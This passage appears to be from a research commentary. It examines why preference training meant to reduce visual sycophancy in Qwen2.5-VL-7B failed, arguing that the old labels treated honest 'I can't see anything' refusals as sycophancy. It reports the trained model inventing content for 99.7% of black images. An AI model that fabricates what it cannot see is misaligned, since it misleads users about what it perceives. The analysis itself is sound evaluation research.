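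The old labels may also explain a failed attempt to reduce sycophancy by training. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,087 examples that the old rule had labelled as visual sycophancy, so that it would prefer its response to the photograph over its response to the black picture. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 71.1%, and the model invented content for 99.7% of black pictures, up from 45.8%.

They attribute this to the model memorising the preferred text without learning to use the image. But in the main test, about 65% of this model's responses that the old rule labelled as sycophancy were refusals. If the training examples had a similar mix, most of the responses the model learned to avoid were honest statements that it couldn't see anything.
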